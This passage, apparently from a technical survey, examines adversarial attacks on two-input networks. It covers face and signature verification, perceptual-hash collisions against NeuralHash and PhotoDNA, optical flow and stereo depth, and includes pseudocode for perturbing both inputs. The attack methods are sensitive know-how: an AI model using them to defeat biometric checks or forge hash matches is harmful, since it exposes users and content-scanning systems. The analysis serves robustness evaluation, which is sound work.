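Mahmoudifar (2026) tested this setting on face verification and reported genuine and impostor pairs separately. The work is a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*. The system finds and aligns each face with a standard detector, crops it to 160 by 160 pixels and passes it to InceptionResnetV1, a public encoder trained on the VGGFace2 face dataset. The encoder produces a vector of 512 numbers for each face, and the pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

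Mahmoudifar used 75 people to set the similarity threshold at 0.227, where the two error rates were equal, and 76 other people for the tests. Without an attack, the system decided 91.7% of 3,789 test pairs correctly, and both error rates were about 8.3%. Mahmoudifar then selected 200 genuine and 200 impostor pairs that the system had decided correctly, so that any wrong decision after the attack would be caused by the attack. The attack changed only the first image in each pair.

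The pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the largest budget, $\varepsilon = 0.010$, is about 1.3 of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. The table gives the share of pairs for which each attack reversed the decision.

| $\varepsilon$ | FGSM, genuine | FGSM, impostor | PGD, genuine | PGD, impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 6.5% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.004 | 14.5% | 29.0% | 16.5% | 32.5% |
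| 0.006 | 22.5% | 43.5% | 27.5% | 55.5% |
| 0.008 | 31.5% | 62.5% | 39.0% | 72.0% |
| 0.010 | 39.5% | 72.0% | 49.5% | 82.5% |

At the smallest budget, PGD gains only one percentage point over FGSM, or two pairs out of 200. At the largest budget, it gains about ten points, as expected, because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

The success rates count only pairs that the system classified correctly before the attack. If the 200 impostor pairs are typical of the rest, about 84% of all impostor pairs would match under PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.010$, which is the 8.3% that already matched plus 82.5% of the others.

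These figures probably understate what a white-box attacker could do. Mahmoudifar's PGD takes seven steps of $\varepsilon/7$, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all seven steps move it in the same direction. If one step goes the other way, the pixel ends at most $\tfrac{5}{7}\varepsilon$ from its original value. The projection has no effect because the steps can never exceed the budget. Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps of size 2 for a budget of 8 on CIFAR10, enough to cover the distance from the original value to the edge five times.

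The setup also makes the attack easier, because the attacker changes the aligned crop just before it enters the encoder. Someone who submits a whole photograph has to produce a perturbation that still works after the system has found, cropped and resized the face. At the smallest budget, about a quarter of one brightness step, just saving the crop would normally erase the perturbation, because ordinary image files store only whole steps.

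### Why impostor pairs were easier to reverse

At every budget, the attacks succeeded more often on impostor pairs than on genuine ones. With 200 pairs of each kind, sampling error is at most about seven percentage points either way, far too little to explain the 33-point gap at $\varepsilon = 0.010$. The direction of the gap matters for security because a false acceptance lets a stranger in, while a false rejection usually makes the right person try again.

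Mahmoudifar suggests that impostor pairs start closer to the threshold, and the average scores support this. Before the attack, the mean similarity was 0.607 for genuine pairs and −0.009 for impostor pairs. The threshold was 0.227, so the genuine mean was 0.380 above it, 1.6 times as far away as the impostor mean, which was 0.236 below it.

Comparing the budgets at which PGD reverses half the pairs tests this explanation. That budget is almost exactly 0.010 for genuine pairs and, by interpolation between the rows of the table, about 0.0055 for impostor pairs, so genuine pairs need about 1.8 times as much. The ratio of the gaps is even closer to this when the gaps are measured as angles. The angle between the embeddings is 53° at a similarity of 0.607, 77° at the threshold and about 91° at a similarity of −0.009. The angle must therefore grow by 24° for the average genuine pair and shrink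 by 14° for the average impostor pair, again a ratio of about 1.8.

The close agreement is partly luck, because averages don't show how the scores are spread. An attack first reverses the decisions on pairs nearest the threshold, and two sets of pairs with the same mean score can have very different numbers of pairs near the threshold. The gradient estimate also depends on the encoder's sensitivity to each image, which may differ between the two kinds of pair. Settling this would require the starting score and gradient of every pair. The evidence also comes from a single master's thesis, which tested one encoder.

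If the gaps are the main cause, the asymmetry depends on the threshold as much as on the encoder. A threshold of 0.30, the midpoint between the two mean similarities, would be equally far from the average genuine pair and the average impostor pair, and a higher one would make genuine pairs easier to attack. Mahmoudifar's threshold accepts about one impostor pair in twelve without any attack. That is far too lenient for a border or a bank, which would need a higher threshold.

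Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues provide some evidence that the threshold has a large effect. They attacked genuine pairs and scored the same altered photographs at two thresholds, one that falsely accepts 1% of impostor pairs and a stricter one that accepts 0.1%. In one test, on the same type of encoder as in Turku, the attack succeeded on 31.0% of the pairs at the lenient threshold and 69.6% at the strict one.

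### Longer attacks and a second face encoder

Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues set out to show that a photograph can keep a valid invisible watermark, a hidden message proving where it came from, and still fail to match its owner. Their first attack ignores the watermark, so it also tests one-input PGD. It uses an $\ell_2$ budget, confines the changes to the face and takes 80 steps, each following the gradient divided by its length. The attack backpropagates through the system's alignment and resizing, so the attacker works on the whole photograph rather than a finished crop.

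The attack minimises $\max(0,\, s - \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a target similarity. This loss also has a flat part, but only where $s < \gamma$. If $\gamma$ is no higher than the threshold, the gradient vanishes only after the attack has succeeded.

The table gives the success rates on 158 genuine pairs from the Chicago Face Database, a collection of frontal studio portraits, with one of the two watermarks tested. The percentages in the column headings are false acceptance rates.

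| $\ell_2$ budget | ArcFace at 1% | ArcFace at 0.1% | FaceNet at 1% | FaceNet at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 1.0 | 1.9% | 15.8% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| 2.0 | 95.6% | 96.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| 3.0 | 96.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

ArcFace resists the attack much better than the other encoder at a budget of 1.0, but doubling the budget removes almost all of the difference. Testing at only one budget could therefore make ArcFace look far more robust or make the two look nearly the same.

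The FaceNet column is the closest to the Turku result, because both use InceptionResnetV1 trained on VGGFace2. A budget of 2.0 spread over a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels averages about 0.0045 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, and Mahmoudifar's largest budget is 0.005 on that scale. Although the average changes are similar in size, the attack succeeds on nearly every genuine pair here and on only 49.5% of them in Turku. The stricter thresholds account for some of this difference. The larger number of steps and the freedom to concentrate the change in a few parts of the face probably contribute too, and the photographs also differ. The two experiments can't separate these causes, but attacks on this type of encoder can clearly succeed more often than they did in Turku.

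A second attack in the same study suggests how much the number and size of the steps matter. To protect the watermark, its objective also penalises large or fine-grained changes. These penalties should, if anything, weaken the attack, but it also runs for 180 steps, which add up to 15 times the budget instead of 2.5 times. On ArcFace, at a budget of 1.0 and the stricter threshold, its success rate was 44.3%, compared with 15.8% for the simpler attack, probably because of the longer run.

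*Doctor Trigger* (2026) reports a similar attack on a system that detects face swaps by comparing a face with a template from the genuine release. Performance is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen swap looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine release. White-box PGD against the template comparison lowered the AUC from 1.000 to 0.000 on 200 test pairs, completely reversing the ranking. The attack made swaps look less suspicious and genuine releases more so, so the AUC of zero does not show how many swaps would have passed at a fixed threshold.

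The same altered images also lowered the AUC of a separate learned model, which the attack hadn't targeted, from 0.999 to 0.081. A detector that used only the image, without a reference, stayed at 0.994. PGD against that detector reduced its AUC to zero as well, so comparing with a reference was no more fragile than using the image alone, though the two methods failed under different perturbations.

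### Signatures, where forgeries are harder to pass

Handwritten signatures show the opposite asymmetry to the Turku faces. Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019), in *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, attacked classifiers rather than siamese networks. They could easily get a genuine signature rejected, even without access to the classifier or its training signatures. Getting a forgery accepted was harder and often took visible noise.

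Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A White-Box False Positive Adversarial Attack Method*, went after the harder case on SigNet, a siamese network trained with the contrastive loss. The attacker has a clear copy of the genuine signature and a forgery of it. The program embeds the genuine signature once, then adjusts the pixels of the forgery for 50 rounds while the network's weights and the genuine image stay the same. (The printed pseudocode feeds the unaltered forgery to the network in every round, which can't be right. The text makes clear that the image being optimised should go there.) The quantity to minimise is a weighted sum of four losses:

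$$L = w_1 L_{\text{attack}} + w_2 L_{\text{difference}} + w_3 L_{\text{style}} + w_4 L_{\text{TV}} .$$

- $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the distance between the two embeddings divided by the threshold, $d/\tau$, and drops to zero once the forgery is close enough to match.
- $L_{\text{difference}}$ adds up the absolute change in every pixel, which keeps the image close to the original forgery.
- $L_{\text{style}}$ compares the two signatures inside the network's layers. For each image it records which features tend to appear together, regardless of where, and penalises differences between the two records. Researchers developed this technique for repainting a photograph in the manner of an artist. Here the "manner" is the signer's handwriting.
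- $L_{\text{TV}}$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle.

The attack got 99.71% of 1,380 forgeries accepted on CEDAR, a standard collection of signatures, and 82.93% of 9,433 on BHSig260-B, a collection in Bengali script. Without the style loss, the rates were 92.32% and 65.02%. Most of the effect therefore comes from pulling the embeddings together, while imitating the handwriting adds about 7 percentage points on CEDAR and about 18 on BHSig260-B.

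Guo and colleagues adapted FGSM, PGD and several related attacks to target the contrastive loss, but these got almost no forgeries accepted. Most had an acceptance rate of 0%, and the best, a version of PGD with the style loss added, reached 2.01%. They attribute this to the blank background of a signature, where any noise stands out. When they tested this idea by restricting the noise to the ink, the rate stayed at 0%. They take this to mean that local details are easy to alter but the overall scale of the signature is hard to preserve.

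The comparison may not show a weakness in PGD itself. On genuine signatures from CEDAR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, PGD succeeded on 0.07% of pairs and FGSM on 100%. PGD had the same budget and 50 steps, so a result this far below FGSM's suggests a problem in the set-up. The contrastive loss is also flat for any forgery beyond the margin, which alone could produce a row of zeros in the results. Finally, the new attack is penalized for changing pixels but has no limit on how much it can change them, while the other attacks had to stay within $\varepsilon$.

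Even so, the thresholds suggest a real reason why forgeries are harder. SigNet accepts a pair only if the embeddings lie within about 0.03 of each other. Almost any disturbance moves a genuine signature out of such a small region, whereas a forgery has to be moved into it. Steps that change every pixel by the same fixed amount may keep overshooting. Guo and colleagues used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each pixel and so would help. A fair test would run PGD on the distance itself, with small steps and the same total change to the image, but nobody has yet reported one for SigNet.

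### From a siamese network to a classifier

A perturbation made for one input of a pair can also fool a separate classifier that labels single images. Kulkarni and Abubakar used a siamese network as a stand-in for a classifier that they could query but not inspect. To attack a target trained on MNIST digits, they sent it 5,000 ordinary photographs, shrunk and converted to greyscale, and recorded which digit it assigned to each. They labelled two photographs a genuine pair if the target assigned them the same digit, and an impostor pair otherwise. They trained the siamese network on 30,000 of these pairs, so it learned which differences between images changed the target's answer.

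They then attacked the siamese network by changing only the left image of a pair until the decision flipped. The update follows the gradient of the output $p$ rather than that of the loss, but this makes little difference. For a genuine pair, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$ and its gradient is $-\nabla p / p$, so raising the loss and lowering the output are the same direction, and the gradients differ in length only by the factor $1/p$. That factor stays between 1 and 2 because the attack starts from a correct decision and stops when $p$ falls below 0.5. The same holds for impostor pairs with $1 - p$ in place of $p$.

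Kulkarni and Abubakar do not project the perturbation or limit its size during the search. They rank the perturbations from many pairs by how much each raised the siamese network's loss relative to its largest pixel change, and take the best one. They then keep only the sign of each pixel's change, multiply it by the budget $\varepsilon$, and add the result to the images they want to attack.

Adding that single pattern to all 10,000 MNIST test digits changed the target's answer for 36.48% of them at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. An earlier attack, which queried its target with images similar to the digits, reached 78.72% at a comparable budget. But the siamese network had never been given a digit, and the pattern came from comparing one photograph with another. The pattern also beat random noise and the lowest-ranked perturbation at every budget tested.

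The stand-in improved with more training pairs. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the average rate rose from 43.5% with 10,000 pairs to 63.5% with 30,000, though a perturbation that large can turn a digit uniformly grey. For a CIFAR10 classifier, with photographs of food as queries, the rates at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ were 37.6% and 42.6%.

All of these percentages count changed labels in a classifier, so none is a success rate against a siamese network. They do show that a perturbation found for one pair can have an effect that doesn't depend on either image in the pair. The impersonation perturbations in the previous section carried over far less well from one photograph to another, but an impersonator has to be matched to one particular person, while Kulkarni and Abubakar counted any change of label as a success.

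## Perturbing both inputs together

A one-input attack assumes that the attacker can't change the reference. This assumption fails when the attacker also supplies the reference, for example by enrolling one photograph and later presenting another, or by making two files and submitting both to a system that looks for near-duplicates.

### Reaching the stored image

*Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (2019) lists three ways to defeat a system that compares a live face with a stored one: avoid the system, disguise the live face, or poison the stored records. It studies a poisoning attack. Person A and an accomplice, B, prepare an image that resembles both of them and get it stored in the database under B's name, so that A can later pass as B.

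This attack still alters only one input, the stored image. To match both people, the stored image's embedding must be within the threshold distance $\tau$ of each of theirs. By the triangle inequality, the embeddings of A and B must then be within $2\tau$ of each other, so A can't choose just anyone as an accomplice. Altering A's later photograph as well removes this limit, because A's embedding can then move towards the stored one.

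An attacker can perturb both inputs if the authority accepts a reference photograph from the applicant, but not if the authority takes the photograph itself, as Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues assume.

### Hash collisions

The clearest published cases of attackers changing both inputs come from perceptual hashing. A perceptual hash function turns an image into a short code, or hash, that should stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image. Online platforms find copies of known illegal images by comparing the hash of each upload with stored hashes of those images. As in a siamese network, the same function processes both images, though it can be a neural network, as in Apple's NeuralHash, or another kind of function, as in Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

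Cryptographers have separate names for the one-input and two-input problems, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel apply these names to images in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. In a second-preimage attack, one image stays fixed and the attacker looks for a different-looking image with the same hash. In a collision attack, the attacker may choose both images.

Many papers use "collision" for both. In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) add noise to one image until its hash equals that of a second, unchanged image. They acknowledge that this is technically a second-preimage attack. In white-box tests on 256-bit hashes, the attack produced an exact match for 94.1% to 100% of image pairs, depending on the hash function. In their scenario, an attacker alters an image that will go into the bank so that its hash equals that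 of a harmless picture, and the service then flags every copy of the harmless picture.

An attacker who can choose both images has an advantage even before changing any pixels. NeuralHash produces a 96-bit hash. If the bits behaved like independent coin tosses, an attacker trying random images would need about $2^{96}$ images to match one given hash, but only about $2^{48}$ to find any two that match each other. The second number is much smaller because $n$ images form about $n^2/2$ pairs.

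Real photographs of faces collide far sooner. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found the first NeuralHash collision between different-looking faces after about $2^{16}$ images (roughly 70,000), which form about 2.5 billion pairs. For faces, many of the hash bits are biased towards 0 or 1, and many depend on each other. A set of 202,599 photographs without people produced no such collisions. PhotoDNA accepts near matches, and its first false match between faces came after $2^{17}$ images at a strict threshold and after $2^{14.6}$ (about 25,000) at a looser one. Nobody had altered these images to make them match. An attacker who can choose both images could therefore start from a pair whose hashes are already close, leaving less distance for the perturbations to close.

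*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) uses gradient methods and quadratic programming to produce exact collisions and second preimages. It reports success rates at or near 100%, in seconds or minutes on a laptop. The news site CyberInsider describes the collisions as two completely different images that the attacker modifies until their hashes are identical. It also reports that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use. We can't judge from these success rates how much easier the task becomes when both images may change, because second-preimage attacks already succeed almost every time. A comparison would have to measure how large a change each attack needs.

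A collision attack also needs a rule for when two images count as different. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) requires the two images to be at least a set $\ell_2$ distance apart. This test is rough because a brightened copy of a photograph can also be far from the original in $\ell_2$. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel judged similarity by what a person would see.

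Limiting how far each image can move from its original also keeps the two apart, but only when the budget is small. If the two images differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ at every pixel, a budget of $\varepsilon$ per image is enough to make them identical, and any encoder would then declare a match.

### Two gradients and one score

With separate perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the objective from the one-input attack becomes

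$$\max_{\lVert\delta_1\rVert \le \varepsilon,\; \lVert\delta_2\rVert \le \varepsilon} \; t \, d_W(x_1 + \delta_1,\; x_2 + \delta_2),$$

where $t$ is still 1 for a genuine pair and −1 for an impostor pair. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget for each image, PGD on both inputs looks like this:

```
t = 1 if the pair is genuine, else -1
a = clip(x1 + noise(-eps, eps), lo, hi)
b = clip(x2 + noise(-eps, eps), lo, hi)       # separate noise

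repeat K times:
    d = distance(g(a), g(b))                  # one score
    Ga, Gb = gradients of (t * d) with respect to a and b
    a = a + alpha * sign(Ga)                  # two steps
    b = b + alpha * sign(Gb)
    a = clip(a, x1 - eps, x1 + eps)           # two projections
    b = clip(b, x2 - eps, x2 + eps)
    a, b = clip(a, lo, hi), clip(b, lo, hi)
    match = distance(g(a), g(b)) < tau
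    if match != (t == 1): return a, b

report failure
```

A single backward pass from the score gives the gradients for both images. The attack then updates each image using its own gradient and projects it back to within the allowed distance of its original. The attack must draw noise separately for each image, because two identical images that receive the same noise stay identical.

Each step costs about twice as much as in the one-input attack, because the program can't reuse a stored embedding of the reference.

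**Simultaneous and alternating updates.** The loop above moves both images using gradients from the same moment. Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020), in *Stereopagnosia*, do the same in their attack on stereo networks, which estimate depth from a left and a right camera image. (Their printed update replaces the perturbation at each step instead of adding to it, which must be a slip, because the text describes the steps as accumulating. With their usual 40 steps of $\varepsilon/40$, the printed version would end with a fortieth of the budget.)

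An attack can also update the images in turn, by moving the first image, embedding it again, and then computing the gradient for the second. Both methods need one forward and one backward pass per image in each round. Simultaneous updates usually run faster because the hardware can process the two images as one batch.

Updating both inputs at once gives nearly the same result as alternating between them when the steps are small, but the results can differ when the attacker pulls an impostor pair together. Suppose each embedding is a single number, the two are 0.04 apart, and one step moves an embedding by 0.04. If both move at once, they swap places and stay 0.04 apart, and the next step swaps them back. With a threshold of about 0.03, like that of the signature network SigNet, the attack would never succeed. With alternating updates, the first embedding lands on the second, so the distance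 drops to zero. Smaller steps also fix the problem. It doesn't affect genuine pairs, because the attack pushes their embeddings apart.

When the two images share one $\ell_2$ budget, alternating updates can leave the second image unchanged, because the first image's perturbation may use the whole budget and then be held fixed. The program should update both perturbations and then, if their combined length is over the budget, shrink them by the same factor.

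### How much the second perturbation adds

Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the gradients of $t\,d$ with respect to the two images. For small perturbations,

$$t\,\Delta d \;\approx\; G_1^\top \delta_1 + G_2^\top \delta_2 .$$

The two terms don't interact to first order, so the attacker can maximise each separately if each image has its own budget. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the first image contributes $\varepsilon\lVert G_1\rVert_1$ and the second adds $\varepsilon\lVert G_2\rVert_1$. If the two norms are equal, the total is about double that of the one-input attack.

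An $\ell_2$ budget for each image works the same way, except that the best perturbation points along the gradient and contributes $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's length. If the pair shares one $\ell_2$ budget, $\lVert\delta_1\rVert_2^2 + \lVert\delta_2\rVert_2^2 \le \varepsilon^2$, the attacker can treat the two perturbations as one long vector. The corresponding gradient is $G_1$ followed by $G_2$, and its length is $\sqrt{\lVert G_1\rVert_2^2 + \lVert G_2\rVert_2^2}$.

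| Budget | Change from one input | Change from both inputs | Gain if the two norms are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, $\varepsilon$ per image | $\varepsilon\lVert G_1\rVert_1$ | $\varepsilon(\lVert G_1\rVert_1 + \lVert G_2\rVert_1)$ | 2 |
| $\ell_2$, $\varepsilon$ per image | $\varepsilon\lVert G_1\rVert_2$ | $\varepsilon(\lVert G_1\rVert_2 + \lVert G_2\rVert_2)$ | 2 |
| $\ell_2$, $\varepsilon$ for the pair | $\varepsilon\lVert G_1\rVert_2$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\lVert G_1\rVert_2^2 + \lVert G_2\rVert_2^2}$ | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

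For example, if the gradients for the two images have lengths 3 and 4, an $\ell_2$ attack on the more sensitive image changes the distance by $4\varepsilon$. An attack on both changes it by $5\varepsilon$ with a shared budget and by $7\varepsilon$ with a budget for each image. If the budget instead limited the sum of the two norms, perturbing the second image would add nothing to first order, because the attacker would put the whole perturbation on the more sensitive one. Whether a two-input attack counts as stronger therefore depends partly on how the tester measures the budget.

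The gain from perturbing both inputs also depends on which single-input perturbation the tester compares it with. With the squaring encoder, $g(x) = x^2$, and inputs 1 and 3, moving each input 0.1 away from the other raises the distance by 0.8. This is over four times the increase from moving just the first input, but only 1.3 times the increase from moving just the second.

When the change in distance doubles, the attack needs about half the budget per image to cross the same gap, but the number of successful attacks doesn't necessarily double. In Mahmoudifar's face experiment, one-input PGD needed $\varepsilon = 0.010$ to reverse about half the genuine pairs. If the two gradients were equally large and the linear approximation held, a two-input attack would reverse about half at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. By interpolation, the one-input attack reversed only about 22% at that budget. The two-input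 figure is a prediction, and the approximation gets worse as the perturbations grow.

Stacking the two images into one array, as the wrapper for standard attack libraries does, does not change which perturbations the $\ell_\infty$ bound allows. The largest change anywhere in the array is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when the largest change in each image is at most $\varepsilon$.

The $\ell_2$ set does change, because squared lengths add. Two perturbations of length $\varepsilon$ have a combined length of $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, so an array budget of $\varepsilon$ excludes them. Raising the array budget to $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ allows them, but it also allows a perturbation of length $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ to one image while the other is unchanged.

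*A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) uses the larger shared budget to attack networks that estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames. It limits the combined $\ell_2$ length to $\varepsilon_2\sqrt{2IC}$, where $I$ is the number of pixels in a frame and $C$ the number of colour channels. The factor of 2 accounts for the two frames, so $\varepsilon_2 = 0.01$ means an average change of 1% of the colour range across both. Compared with a one-frame attack at the same average change, the expected gain for equal gradients is $\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2} = 2$. If a paper reports only "an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$", readers can't tell whether to expect a gain of 1.41 or 2.

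### A linear encoder worked through

A very small encoder makes these differences easy to check by hand. Let $g(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two coordinates of a single input. The inputs $u = (0.5, 0.2)$ and $v = (0.4, 0.5)$ are a genuine pair with embeddings 0.8 and 0.3. The distance between the embeddings is 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so the pair matches.

The gradient of the distance is $(2, -1)$ with respect to $u$ and $(-2, 1)$ with respect to $v$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 per input, the attacker therefore adds $(0.05, -0.05)$ to $u$ and $(-0.05, 0.05)$ to $v$.

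| What changes | $u$ | $v$ | $g(u)$ | $g(v)$ | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.50, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.50) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | match |
| $u$ only | (0.55, 0.15) | (0.40, 0.50) | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | match |
| Both, each with its own perturbation | (0.55, 0.15) | (0.35, 0.55) | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 | non-match |
| Both, with the same perturbation | (0.55, 0.15) | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 | match |

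Each gradient has an $\ell_1$ norm of 3, so each perturbation adds $0.05 \times 3 = 0.15$ to the distance. The distance starts 0.2 below the threshold, so it crosses only if both inputs are perturbed. A tester who perturbed only $u$ would call this pair robust at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

The $\ell_2$ norm of each gradient is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.08, the distance rises to 0.68 if only $u$ changes, to 0.75 if both inputs share the budget, and to 0.86 if each has its own. The pair fails to match in the last two cases.

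### The same perturbation on both inputs

The last row of the table shows why a two-input attack needs two different perturbations. If both inputs receive the same $\delta$, a linear encoder adds $g(\delta)$ to both embeddings, so the difference between them doesn't change, however large $\delta$ is.

For a nonlinear encoder, the difference between the embeddings becomes approximately

$$g(x_1 + \delta) - g(x_2 + \delta) \;\approx\; z_1 - z_2 + \big(J(x_1) - J(x_2)\big)\,\delta .$$

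The perturbation cancels to the extent that the encoder responds in the same way near both images. For it to cancel exactly for every pair and every $\delta$, the shift $g(x + \delta) - g(x)$ has to be the same at every $x$. Among continuous encoders, only linear ones, possibly with a constant added, have this property. (The distance alone can survive in special cases. An encoder that maps a number $x$ to the point $(\cos x, \sin x)$ on a circle turns both embeddings by the same angle, so they stay equally far apart.)

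With the squaring encoder, the effects of a shared perturbation partly cancel. Adding 0.1 to both inputs, 1 and 3, raises the distance from 8 to 8.4, half the increase from separate perturbations. In general, the best shared perturbation under an $\ell_\infty$ budget changes the distance by about $\varepsilon\lVert G_1 + G_2\rVert_1$. This is never more than the $\varepsilon(\lVert G_1\rVert_1 + \lVert G_2\rVert_1)$ from separate perturbations, and it is much less when the gradients are nearly opposite.

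Schmalfuss and colleagues compared shared and separate perturbations on motion-estimation networks, calling them "joint" and "disjoint". Their "joint" attack is therefore different from the joint loop above. They optimized the attacks to make each network output zero motion, with $\varepsilon_2 = 0.005$ on KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. The table shows the average distance between the estimated motion and zero, so a smaller number means a stronger attack.

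| Network | Separate perturbations | Same perturbation on both frames |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 3.22 | 4.16 |
| SpyNet | 4.54 | 5.84 |
| PWCNet | 4.28 | 3.82 |
| RAFT | 3.76 | 5.35 |
| GMA | 3.59 | 4.78 |

Separate perturbations were stronger than shared ones against four of the five networks. Shared perturbations still worked, as expected for nonlinear networks. These networks estimate motion rather than whether two images match, so the results show the general pattern but not how large the difference would be in face verification.

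If shared and separate perturbations had the same budget, the PWCNet result can't reflect the best possible attacks. A shared perturbation is the special case in which two separate perturbations are equal, so the best separate pair must do at least as well. The search, which ran for only 20 steps per frame pair in the main tests, probably stopped at a worse solution.

The order also reversed for all five networks when Schmalfuss and colleagues trained one pattern to work on many frame pairs, though the differences were small. On RAFT, separate patterns reached 28.88 and a shared one 28.53. The same change in order appeared when the goal was to reverse the motion instead of erasing it, which counts against one possible explanation they considered, that a shared pattern helps by adding something that visibly doesn't move. If computing time allows, it makes sense to run both attacks and keep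 the stronger result for each pair.

### A limit on what both perturbations can do

Gradients estimate the effect of a small perturbation, but the actual effect can be larger. Guaranteeing an upper bound requires a limit on how much the embedding can change relative to the input. An encoder $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz if moving an input by some amount moves its embedding by at most $L$ times as much, so that $\lVert g(x) - g(y)\rVert_2 \le L\lVert x - y\rVert$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$. The value of $L$ depends on the norm used for the images.

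To go from one perturbed embedding to the other, one can first return to $g(x_1)$, cross to $g(x_2)$ and then move to $g(x_2 + \delta_2)$. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance is no longer than this detour:

$$\begin{aligned}
d(x_1 + \delta_1, x_2 + \delta_2) &\le \lVert g(x_1 + \delta_1) - g(x_1)\rVert_2 + d(x_1, x_2) + \lVert g(x_2) - g(x_2 + \delta_2)\rVert_2 \\
&\le d(x_1, x_2) + L\big(\lVert\delta_1\rVert + \lVert\delta_2\rVert\big).
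\end{aligned}$$

Swapping the roles of the original and perturbed pairs gives the same limit on how far the distance can fall. Therefore

$$\big\lvert d(x_1 + \delta_1, x_2 + \delta_2) - d(x_1, x_2)\big\rvert \;\le\; L\big(\lVert\delta_1\rVert + \lVert\delta_2\rVert\big).$$

A pair keeps its decision as long as the right-hand side is smaller than the gap $\lvert\tau - d\rvert$. If only one input changes, the guarantee holds for every $\varepsilon$ below $\lvert\tau - d\rvert / L$. If both change, each perturbation must be smaller than $\lvert\tau - d\rvert / (2L)$, half the limit for one input. With a shared $\ell_2$ budget, the lengths of the two perturbations add up to at most $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, so the guaranteed budget shrinks by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2.

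In the linear example, $L = 3$ for the $\ell_\infty$ norm and the gap is 0.2. The guarantee covers budgets below 0.067 when one input is perturbed and below 0.033 per input when both are. The budget of 0.05 lies between these limits, which is why the one-input attack failed on this pair and the two-input attack succeeded.

For a deep encoder, the limits are usually much less exact. Schmalfuss and colleagues point out that computing the exact Lipschitz constant $L$ of a neural network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A guarantee needs an upper bound on $L$, which requires analyzing the particular architecture. An attack gives only a lower bound. If a perturbation of size 0.01 moves an embedding by 0.5, then $L$ is at least 50, but a stronger attack might show that it is higher.

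A single $L$ also has to be large enough for the steepest part of the encoder, even if neither image is near it. If we instead use separate limits $L_1$ and $L_2$ on the encoder's steepness within the budget around each image, the bound becomes $L_1\lVert\delta_1\rVert + L_2\lVert\delta_2\rVert$. When $L_1 = 3L_2$, perturbing both images lowers the guaranteed budget by only a quarter compared with perturbing the first alone.

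## One or both inputs in stereo matching and object tracking

The estimate that perturbing both inputs instead of one can double the change in the score comes from a linear approximation. Researchers have measured what the second perturbation adds in stereo matching and object tracking. Networks in both fields pass two images through an encoder with shared weights, as a siamese network does, but stereo networks output a depth map and trackers output a location instead of a match decision.

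### How a stereo network finds depth

A stereo camera takes two photographs at once through lenses set side by side. An object appears further to the left in the right-hand photograph than in the left-hand one, and the size of this shift in pixels is its disparity, $d$. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $b$ is the distance between the lenses, the depth of the object is

$$z = \frac{f\,b}{d} .$$

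With $f = 700$ and $b = 0.5$ metres, an object with a disparity of 35 pixels is 10 metres away, and one with a disparity of 7 pixels is 50 metres away. Overestimating both disparities by 3 pixels would put the first object at 9.2 metres and the second at 35 metres.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical stereo network into four stages. First, a shared encoder turns each image into a grid of feature vectors. The network then compares each vector from the left image with candidates in the same row of the right image, and stores the results in a table called the cost volume. The third stage smooths this table using neighbouring positions, and the fourth turns it into one disparity per pixel. The first two stages resemble a siamese network that compares thousands of pairs of small patches at once. Nearly all of these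 are impostor pairs, because each left patch has at most one true match.

### One image against both

In *Stereopagnosia*, Wong and colleagues attacked three networks that compare features in different ways. AANet correlates them, DeepPruner searches for matching patches, and PSMNet stacks the two sets of features and compares them with learned filters. The main tests used 40 stereo image pairs of driving scenes from the KITTI 2015 collection, shrunk to about 256 by 640 pixels.

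The attacks raise the error between the predicted disparity and the true one. Since the true disparity is part of the loss, the attacker doesn't need different signs for genuine and impostor pairs. Each image gets its own perturbation of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel. The largest $\varepsilon$, 0.02, is about five of the 255 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

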